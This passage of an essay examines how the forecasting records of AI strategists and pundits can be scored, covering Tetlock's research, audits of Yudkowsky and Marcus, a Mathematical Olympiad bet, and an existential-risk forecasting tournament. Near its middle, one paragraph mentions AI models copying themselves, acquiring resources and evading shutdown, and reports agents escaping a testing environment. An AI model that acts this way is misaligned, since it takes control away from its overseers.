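His evidence is mostly about speed, though. Mathematical results show that AI is becoming more capable, but someone as optimistic as Barnett could accept all of them and still expect developers to keep control. Christiano also said in Toronto that the field had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. That would be stronger evidence if he had published those signs a few years earlier, along with the signs he would expect if the danger were small.

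## What happens to reputations when predictions are never settled?

In 1984 Philip Tetlock, a newly tenured psychologist at Berkeley, was following a bitter American argument about the Soviet Union. Liberals feared that Ronald Reagan's hard line would drive Soviet leaders back towards Stalinism or into a nuclear war. Conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change, though the West could contain it. Mikhail Gorbachev then introduced reforms far more radical than either side had expected, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed. Tetlock recalls in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* that nearly everyone still felt they had been right. Conservatives said Reagan's pressure had forced the change, and liberals said the failing Soviet economy would have forced it anyway.

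Each explanation depends on what would have happened under another president, so events couldn't refute either. According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), the episode reminded Tetlock of an old term, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", for a situation in which people get no feedback and correct nothing. Tetlock decided to make experts commit to answers in advance, and to keep those answers until he could check them.

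### Scoring 284 experts

The experts in Tetlock's 2005 study typically had a doctorate and about twelve years' experience. According to *Expert Political judgment*, a summary with the same title as Tetlock's book, they rated three possible outcomes for each question on a scale from 0 to 10. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it, and economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

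Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well a person separates what happens from what doesn't. If the three outcomes are equally common, someone who always gives each a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

The experts beat Berkeley undergraduates, but did no better on average than well-informed people from other fields. They were also less accurate than simple rules that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events experts called 90% likely happened only about 70% of the time. Their average Brier score on those predictions would be (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, the same as if they had answered 50% every time.

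In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that the average expert in the study did only slightly better than random guessing, and that one group of experts did much worse than guessing. Newspapers often reported that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, deny that the study showed this.

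Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock's questions were unusually hard, because he left out any that experts would have found too easy. Experts might look much better on questions their field has settled. That is a good defence of experts in general, but it doesn't help AI strategists much, since the questions that divide them are hard and controversial.

Better forecasters differed from worse ones in thinking style, not in ideology or qualifications. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea and often call events certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas and say "however" more often. Hedgehogs made worse forecasts than foxes, whether they expected disaster or a golden age.

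Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. According to LeCompte's review of the book, *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs changed their views after a wrong forecast by only 19% of what Bayes' rule required, and foxes by 59%. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes 60%.

This difference can make a hedgehog confident without any net evidence. Suppose two experts each begin 50% sure of a theory. Five of its predictions come true and five fail, in alternation, and each result should multiply or divide the odds on the theory by 7/3. The results cancel out, so both experts should end where they began. If they update at the rates Tetlock found, they end up here:

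Hedgehog: 90% sure of the theory  
Fox: 49% sure

Tetlock also found that experts in demand with the media were more overconfident than obscure ones. Experts who weighed both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). These relationships are modest, with a balanced style accounting for about 14% of the variation in overconfidence and 8% in fame. The cause could also run either way, since journalists may seek out confident people and confident people may seek out journalists.

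Tetlock thinks journalists do choose this way, and that a producer will book an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who expects little to change. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, a *New Yorker* review of the book, adds that viewers don't want to hear a forecast they could have made themselves.

### What a wrong prediction costs

Tetlock's study can't show how a bad forecast affects a forecaster's reputation, because its participants were anonymous. Tetlock and colleagues explain that wary professionals would take part only if he promised not to name them. Anonymity may have made some participants more careless than they would have been in public, and others more candid.

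Famous commentators have been reluctant to have their predictions scored. At best, a forecasting tournament would leave them as famous as they already are. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that more than 90% of those Gardner invited to join tournaments turned him down. A few would take part only anonymously. Some said they had no time, which may have been true, and others said they didn't make predictions. Tetlock thought this last answer was wrong, because their columns are full of warnings about what "could" happen.

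A commentator's reputation may suffer little even if they admit that a forecast was insincere. In a later session of the course, published by Edge, Tetlock describes how the pundit Dick Morris predicted on Fox News that Mitt Romney would surge in the 2012 presidential election. Morris later said he had known the campaign was failing and had wanted to encourage his own side. Tetlock believes audiences forgive this in people they see as allies. He also thinks most commentators couldn't say how much they were aiming for accuracy and how much for loyalty.

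There is little direct evidence about careers. Long Now Foundation's *The Iraq Gamble* describes an article in which the journalist Jebediah Reed compared four pundits who had supported the invasion of Iraq with four who had opposed it. Reed found that the supporters had prospered and the opponents had not. But he chose the supporters partly for their influence, so their success isn't surprising. A fair test would follow everyone who took a public position before the war.

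Some predictions are also settled too late to affect anyone's career. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked forecasters to make predictions up to 25 years ahead. Both rounds covered the spread of nuclear weapons, and the 1997 round also covered national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists had beaten generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had been rushed, so this is weak evidence that long-range expertise exists. The 1997 forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the next hundred years, and those estimates can't be fully scored until 2097.

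The scores also depended on how the researchers treated near misses. The specialists' lead grew if the researchers counted Iran as having acquired the bomb, as many specialists had feared, but vanished if they assumed that a nuclear war specialists had thought unlikely had taken place. So even after 25 years, two honest judges could disagree about who had the better record if only one of them counted disasters that almost happened.

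### An audit of Yudkowsky

AI strategists have no study like Tetlock's, but one of them, Yudkowsky, has had an unusually thorough review. In April 2022 he published an essay suggesting that AI was almost certain to kill humanity and that people could only hope to "die with dignity". Two months later the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022), which advised readers not to give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI for a long time. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-middle single-digit percentage.

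Two of Garfinkel's six examples have been settled, and both predictions were wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The team had begun designing a new programming language for the job.

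A reader can count both predictions as misses but can't give either a Brier score, because Yudkowsky didn't attach a probability to either date. He called the misuse of nanotechnology a virtual certainty once the technology existed, but described the year as "my own guess".

The other examples are harder to judge. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power making "a brain in a box in a basement" that would improve itself and rapidly transform the world. Garfinkel argued that the following decade was evidence against this, because progress had required enormous amounts of computing power and data. That objection is even stronger now, in late 2026, but METR's findings at Anthropic make the idea of AI speeding up its own improvement seem more plausible than it did in 2022.

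Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's case in the early 2010s had too many gaps to justify a risk of around 50%, and that Yudkowsky later relied too heavily on theorems about rational choice, which may have little bearing on how real AI systems behave. These count as errors only for readers who accept Garfinkel's criticisms. Finally, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account, although he had disowned his work from before 2003.

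Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller review would surely be more favourable. He also gave about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. He defended the selection by saying that Yudkowsky already had many admirers and often drew attention to his own successes.

That selection matters a great deal. Suppose two strategists have each made 40 checkable claims, and one got 90% right while the other got 60% right. The first has 4 misses and the second has 16, so a critic who wants two clear failures can find them in either record. Finding them therefore does little to show which kind of strategist the critic is describing. Garfinkel's list still supports his weaker conclusion, that Yudkowsky has sometimes made dramatic predictions that failed.

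A fair audit would also count successes. Yudkowsky took human-level AI seriously long before most researchers did, and he says that his side of the debate with Hanson has held up better. Garfinkel acknowledges that Hanson made a bad miss in praising Cyc, an attempt to build AI from hand-written facts that now looks like a dead end. But successes are as hard to judge as failures. One critic refused to count Yudkowsky's informal successes as a track record, then promoted Garfinkel's equally informal list of failures. When another participant pointed out the inconsistency, the critic replied that neither was a real record, but that someone who boasts of foresight invites people to point out mistakes. That seems reasonable if the critic is at least as strict about what counts as a mistake as about what counts as a success.

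The age of the examples is another weakness. People change a good deal after 20, and Garfinkel admitted that using the nanotechnology prediction might be unfair. He kept it because, like Yudkowsky's current view, it was a confident minority belief that a new technology would soon kill everyone. The resemblance is real, but a reader who discounts the two early predictions will find no settled failures on the list.

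### Originality and calibration

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel was measuring the wrong thing. He considered Yudkowsky to have been among the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic, and argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, which cautious people avoid mainly by making no large claims. Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be unusually original without his probabilities deserving unusual weight, and that the field had moved on from asking whether to take AI risk seriously to asking how large the risk was.

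Each was right about a different use of an adviser. A researcher looking for neglected dangers can benefit from someone who has ten bold ideas, two of them important. A funder dividing money between AI and pandemics needs to know how likely each danger is. Another participant worked through the funder's case, assuming that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic would then matter in only one world in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. At a 50% chance of doom, it would matter in one world in two, so the same grant would be 5,000 times as valuable.

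Ngo agreed that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's literal probabilities. He suggested correcting them for overconfidence and giving the corrected view substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and other researchers are 10% sure. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's 90% to 45% and gives it 30% of the weight gets 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. The research then looks twice as promising as it did to the other researchers, a difference Ngo thought would rarely decide a grant.

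The method depends on knowing how large a correction to make. Ngo's halving was only an illustration, and nobody could have calculated the right figure from Yudkowsky's record because it contained almost no stated probabilities for questions that had since been resolved.

### One bet that ended

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to fill that gap in late 2021. Christiano expected AI to transform the world through fairly smooth growth, while Yudkowsky thought life might go on much as usual until things suddenly went very wrong. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including company spending, profits and breaks in measured trends. Yudkowsky replied that they would both predict the next few years by extending the same straight trend lines, and suggested that Christiano publish a five-year forecast instead.

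Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025 at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at about 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the event unlikely. Their Brier scores, taking the figures as exact, were:

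Yudkowsky: (0.16 − 1)² = 0.71  
Christiano: (0.08 − 1)² = 0.85

The result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it should double a reader's odds in Yudkowsky's favour. Someone who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky 67%, and someone who had given him 10% should now give him 18%. Christiano had written in early 2022 that a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the same factor of two. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84 in Christiano's favour, and someone who had trusted both equally would have moved only to 52% for Christiano.

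One bet about mathematics is little evidence about doom, and even a reputation for forecasting AI's progress in mathematics would take a long series of bets to establish. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% was correct for every question in a series of similar, independent bets. Christiano would still win most of them, since the event would usually not happen. An undecided reader would need to see about 85 bets, on average, to reach 95% confidence in Yudkowsky's figures. Far fewer would be needed if the two disagreed more sharply on each bet, but they had trouble finding even this one.

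A second forecast shows why the rules matter. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. In 2024 a Google DeepMind system solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But Christiano had specified that problem 3 would count as the hardest if it was about combinatorics and problem 6 was about algebra. Both were true in 2024, and the system failed problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 counted, and neither company's system solved it. Without the rule, each side could have claimed victory by choosing a different problem as the hardest.

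### The same audit for a sceptic

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that today's approach to AI is unreliable and that companies oversell it. Like Yudkowsky, he has a large audience and a long public record. Some of his best-known dated claims are:

| Date | Claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" | Disputed, with no test or deadline |
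| May 2022 | AI will not pass three of five listed tests by 2029 | Open |
| March 2024 | No GPT-5 that year, or a disappointing one | Right |
| March 2024 | No robust cure that year for AI inventing facts | Right |
| April 2024 | AI will not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

This list is selected too, and famous claims tend to be bold. Taken at face value, the 2022 claim about a wall looks wrong. AI went from struggling with school mathematics to Olympiad gold in about three years, and by autumn 2026 it was producing hundreds of new mathematical results. METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up, when a wall should have slowed it down. Marcus has replied that he was writing about reliability and understanding, not predicting that all progress would stop. AI systems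 do still invent facts. But the essay's title made the broader claim, and it gave readers no measure for telling the two claims apart.

Marcus, like Yudkowsky in 2008, has a contested theory about how to build better AI. He has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. When Google DeepMind's hybrid system reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad, Marcus presented it as support for this view. A year later the two companies won gold with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. That counts against the idea that mathematics at this level requires a hybrid, though hybrids may still be better for other purposes.

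The open claims have clearer tests. Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on the five tests from 2022: following a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The film, novel and proof tests now look within reach, and passing those three would be enough for Marcus to lose. Musk never accepted the bet, so there may be no agreed judge to decide the result.

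Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, did accept a bet on the ten tasks, which also include writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A panel will decide who wins. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if he loses, and Brundage will give $20,000 if Marcus wins. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even on average if AI has a 20 / 22, or 91%, chance of succeeding. Marcus would gain on average at any lower chance, so his side of the bet shows only that he thought success was less than 91% likely.

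Marcus's three correct predictions all said that something dramatic would not happen within two years, which is usually a safe prediction. His forecast about human-level intelligence contradicted Musk, whom he had offered a $1 million bet, but most researchers would have agreed with Marcus. If Marcus gave Musk's prediction a 2% chance and a rival gave it 10%, its failure multiplies the odds in favour of Marcus by only 0.98 / 0.90, or 1.09. He would need about eight such successes to earn as much credit as Yudkowsky earned from the Olympiad.

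## Would scoring what can be scored correct the incentives?

Yudkowsky and Marcus have few settled predictions, partly because nobody required them and their opponents to answer the same dated questions. Tetlock and colleagues argue that such a requirement would change how rival camps behave. People who know that events may soon contradict them tend to make more careful claims, and a camp that keeps losing has to admit its mistakes or play them down. The team that won the intelligence community's tournament was only about as overconfident as weather forecasters, who are known for good calibration. But most of its members had no side to defend, and they learned the answers fairly soon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps run, tried the idea on a dispute more like the one about AI strategy.

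### Four months of paid argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, or 172 counting each part separately. They first forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's summary of its arguments.

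Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve soon, and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By contrast, entrants to the Future Fund's contest only had to change the judges' minds. Nobody could pay for accuracy about 2050 or 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

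After four months the median forecasts for 2100 were still far apart:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills over 10% of people within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 1% | 6% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither camp persuaded the other much. They suspect that people look harder for evidence on their own side when they no longer expect a result that could embarrass them. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and also overestimated how worried other people were. The first pattern could also arise without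 bias, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Participants gave more mundane reasons in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the argument by then. Another had never changed their mind about anything this complicated in a comment thread. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the organisers spread the effort to persuade over too many questions instead of concentrating on the few that divided people. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes McCluskey as saying he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise.

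Selection may also explain part of the gap between the camps. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who choose to spend months debating extinction probably find it more plausible than most of their colleagues do.

### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. These are the probabilities they had given to the progress that occurred:

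| Measure | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

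How much this should raise a reader's trust in the experts depends on whether the four results in the table are independent. They are close to a single event, because language models improved faster than expected at nearly everything. The results therefore multiply the odds in the experts' favour by a factor closer to 2.5 (24.6 / 9.7) than to the roughly 65 that four independent results would give.

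Questions about climate technology erased the experts' lead over the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

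Over all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and the worst. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual forecasters still failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two camps.

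The institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-range estimates deserved more trust. But accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with people's estimates of the risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not tend towards either high or low estimates.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to judge AI strategists by their near-term forecasts. If a foundation ranked its advisers by their record on benchmarks and company revenue, then asked the top ten about extinction, this evidence suggests it would hear much the same range of answers as from the bottom ten. The foundation would still learn who pays attention and who states honest probabilities, which is worth knowing, but it could not use the ranking to settle the argument about extinction.

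A connection may still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern about AI is 0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. Researchers would then expect to see a correlation of 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so researchers could miss the real connection.

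More questions would reduce the noise, but they wouldn't help if the camps expect the same things in the near term. The organisers found that the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators.

Even if humanity survives to 2100, a reader who began evenly split between the two groups should move only to 50.7% in favour of the superforecasters.

### Searching for a question that would change minds

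The institute next looked for near-term events that the two camps did disagree about. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how they brought together 22 people in two groups. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The groups worked together to find the questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their beliefs the most.

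Poor engagement is less likely to explain the disagreement this time. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and mostly came to understand one another's arguments. Yet they expected the best question they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

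One of their questions shows why. It was whether METR or a similar body would find that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics said a yes would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave a yes only a 1% chance, so they expected the question to move their estimate by 0.01 × 0.9, or about a hundredth of a percentage point. An event that would be very informative can still be a poor test if the people who most need persuading are nearly sure it won't happen. OpenAI's agents did escape a testing environment in July 2026, but a yes requires an independent finding that models have all three abilities.

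The groups disagreed less about the distant future. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, so what happens in the nearer term can eventually provide evidence against one side.

Newer surveys suggest that forecasters' mistakes vary from year to year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, an analysis by the research group with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest, examined forecasts made about 2025. Respondents had expected a top score of 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model reached 81%. They had forecast only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. Someone who had learned from the tournament to raise every forecast about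 AI would have done better on revenue and worse on coding.

The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel that will survey experts repeatedly about AI progress to track who changes their mind and when.

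### Paying people to predict one another

Plans raise questions that will never resolve, such as how much a waiting period would reduce the risk. It is tempting to replace such a question with two that might, by asking for the chance of catastrophe if Congress enacts the wait and the chance if it doesn't. The comparison can mislead badly. Suppose a forecaster believes the following about next year:

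| | Calm year (80% likely) | Alarming year (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Congress enacts the wait | 10% | 70% |
| Risk without the wait | 5% | 20% |
| Risk with the wait | 4% | 16% |

This forecaster thinks the wait cuts the risk by a fifth, whether or not things look bad that year. But Congress is more likely to enact the wait when things look bad, so the forecaster's honest estimates are an 11.6% risk if Congress enacts it and 6.2% if it doesn't. A careless reader would conclude that the wait nearly doubles the risk.

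Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, ask instead what would happen if somebody imposed the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. In the example the answers are 6.4% with the wait and 8% without it. Nobody will ever observe both cases, so the researchers recruit forecasters with good records, divide them into separate teams, and pay each person more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match it is to do the same.

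They tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They assigned 1,284 people at random to three groups. One competed for prizes based on real outcomes, another for prizes based on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group for prizes drawn by lot. On a standardised scale of error, where lower is better, the medians were:

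Scored on outcomes: −0.53  
Scored on the panel's forecasts: −0.52  
Not scored: −0.34

The reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the first group on a second measure, which covered the whole range people thought possible. Even so, it got most of the benefit of scoring without anyone having to wait for the outcome.

However, the panel in this experiment was competing for prizes based on what happened, so people who tried to match it were indirectly trying to be accurate. No such panel exists for extinction, where each group can only try to match the other.

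A second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 Covid-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact with each other, but their rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was too low, at 280,000, when the actual number was just under 379,000. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, though several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. They ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people near the bottom, which later research supported.

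Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers beforehand, or everyone could settle on a lazy guess, since nobody gains by being the only one to work hard. The researchers' remedy is to include at least one person whom everybody knows to be diligent. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 exercise, 7 of 19 respondents admitted that their answers had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average.

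The reward for matching can also favour consensus among forecasters who are all diligent. Suppose they share a starting view that AI will automate AI research in 2030. One of them finds private evidence pointing to 2040, which deserves as much weight as the starting view, so an honest estimate is 2035. Let *k* be the share of weight the evidence deserves (here 0.5) and *w* the importance of matching others compared with being right. If everybody reasons the same way, the best report moves only this fraction of the way from 2030 to 2040:

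*k* / [1 + *w*(1 − *k*)]

That gives 2033 when matching matters as much as truth, and 2031 when it matters nine times as much. If only matching counts, the forecaster should say 2030 and withhold the evidence. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem in their own model by assuming that forecasters start with no opinion, the same special case in which Ottaviani and Sørensen found that advisers could be honest. Large teams that share what they know also reduce the problem, because little evidence stays private.

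The 2022 tournament weakened the incentive to conform by asking each person for two numbers, their own forecast and their prediction of what others would say. Only the second earned the reciprocal reward, so nobody had to give up an unusual belief to win. But the reward then no longer made anyone's own forecast more accurate. It could only identify people who were good at predicting other participants' answers, in the hope that they were also good at predicting events.

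The people who were best at predicting other people's forecasts were less worried about extinction than the rest. Among AI experts, the five best gave a median risk of 0.24% by 2100, compared with 3% for all the experts. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. Superforecasters did well at the task because they were better at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts together. A funder who gave more weight to high scorers might just be favoring members of that group.

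### Authors who mark their own work

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* in February 2026, ten months after publishing it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they compared its numerical predictions with events up to the end of 2025 and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

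In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

The overall figure of 65% depended on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, then across the categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking the median 84%. They rejected both methods because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do. One prediction could also be scored in two ways. The length of coding task that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in their original model, but at 0.66 times the pace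 on an erroneous graph they had shared.

Choosing 65% over 84% made the scenario look worse, which counts against simple self-flattery. But both men had already moved their own expectations later, and slow progress in 2025 supported that change. Someone who doubts their motives could therefore find a self-serving reason for either choice. They published the alternative figures and a spreadsheet of every prediction, so readers can redo the calculation.

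Readers of the AI Futures Project's post mainly faulted its verdicts on wording. The scenario predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and one reader gave that prediction a B or B minus because nobody had said how often. Another asked how the predictions about a fictional model called Agent-1 could be mostly correct when the project's own graph showed that real AI had not reached that model's level. A third objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was "on track". The verdict rested on precautions that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken, and Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the danger.

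The authors agreed with some of the criticism and also thought the grade was arguably too harsh. When they wrote the scenario, they had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers, so the real improvement during 2025 only brought that help up to the level they had assumed at the start.

A scenario also can't earn a Brier score, since it contains no probabilities. Reality moved at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but that grade means little without a rival forecast. If a critic had published the same scenario at half the speed, reality would have been 1.3 times as fast as the critic's version. *AI 2027* was about 1.5 times as fast as reality, so the critic would have been slightly closer. Few critics of the scenario offered a dated alternative, so they could attack its errors without risking errors of their own.

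By November, Mowshowitz had compared METR's measurements at Anthropic with the same scenario and found progress several months ahead of it. The two verdicts cover different periods and measures, so they don't contradict each other. But February was too early to declare the scenario refuted or vindicated.

Other public scorecards leave similar choices to the grader. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Without knowing how hard the questions were, a reader can't tell from either figure whether the forecasters' judgement was good. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) is an outsider's assessment of the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027. It marks three major predictions as on track, one as wrong,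 and four as open or too early to judge. As a useful precaution, it also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

### Turning a complaint into a question

Critics of a current AI policy can do something similar before the outcome is known. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

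Suppose a critic calls the accord empty and a defender calls it a real step forward. Neither claim can be scored, but both people can predict whether all six companies will have hired outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They would need to agree beforehand that "hired" means a signed contract, that an auditor is "outside" if the company owns no part of it, and that a named judge will rule by the end of January 2027, based on public statements. They should also decide how the judge should rule if a company says it has an auditor but won't say who.

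Say the critic gives 30% and the defender 85%. Their Brier scores would be:

| | All six hire auditors | At least one doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Critic (30%) | (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| Defender (85%) | (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 | 0.85² = 0.7225 |

A reader who initially trusted both equally should put 74% on the defender being right if all six comply, and 82% on the critic being right if any of them doesn't. That is a large shift for a single question, and it would come within weeks.

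The shift would be in who seems better at predicting whether companies meet deadlines. The critic's complaint may have been that the auditors will be weak, and a company can hire a weak auditor quickly. A harsher critic, who thinks the accord is only for show, might put the chance of full compliance at 95%, higher than the defender does. Suppose the chance that all six companies hire auditors is 85% if the accord is valuable and 80% if it is only for show. Full compliance should then raise an undecided reader's belief that the accord is valuable from 50% to only 51.5%.

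Further questions come closer to the real disagreement, but take longer to answer and are harder to interpret:

| Question | Answer available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Have all six hired outside auditors? | January 2027 | Whether the auditors can see anything important |
| Did every auditor test a model before its release? | Late 2027 | Whether the company acted on the results |
| Did any company delay a release because of an audit? | Late 2027 | Whether a lack of delays means safe models or timid auditors |
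| Is catastrophe less likely than it would be without the accord? | Never | |

A critic who expects weak auditors should be willing to give low probabilities on the second and third questions. If the critic won't answer any of them, readers can reasonably wonder what the accord would have to achieve to earn the critic's approval. They can wonder the same about a defender who will forecast only the first question.

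### Who chooses the questions?

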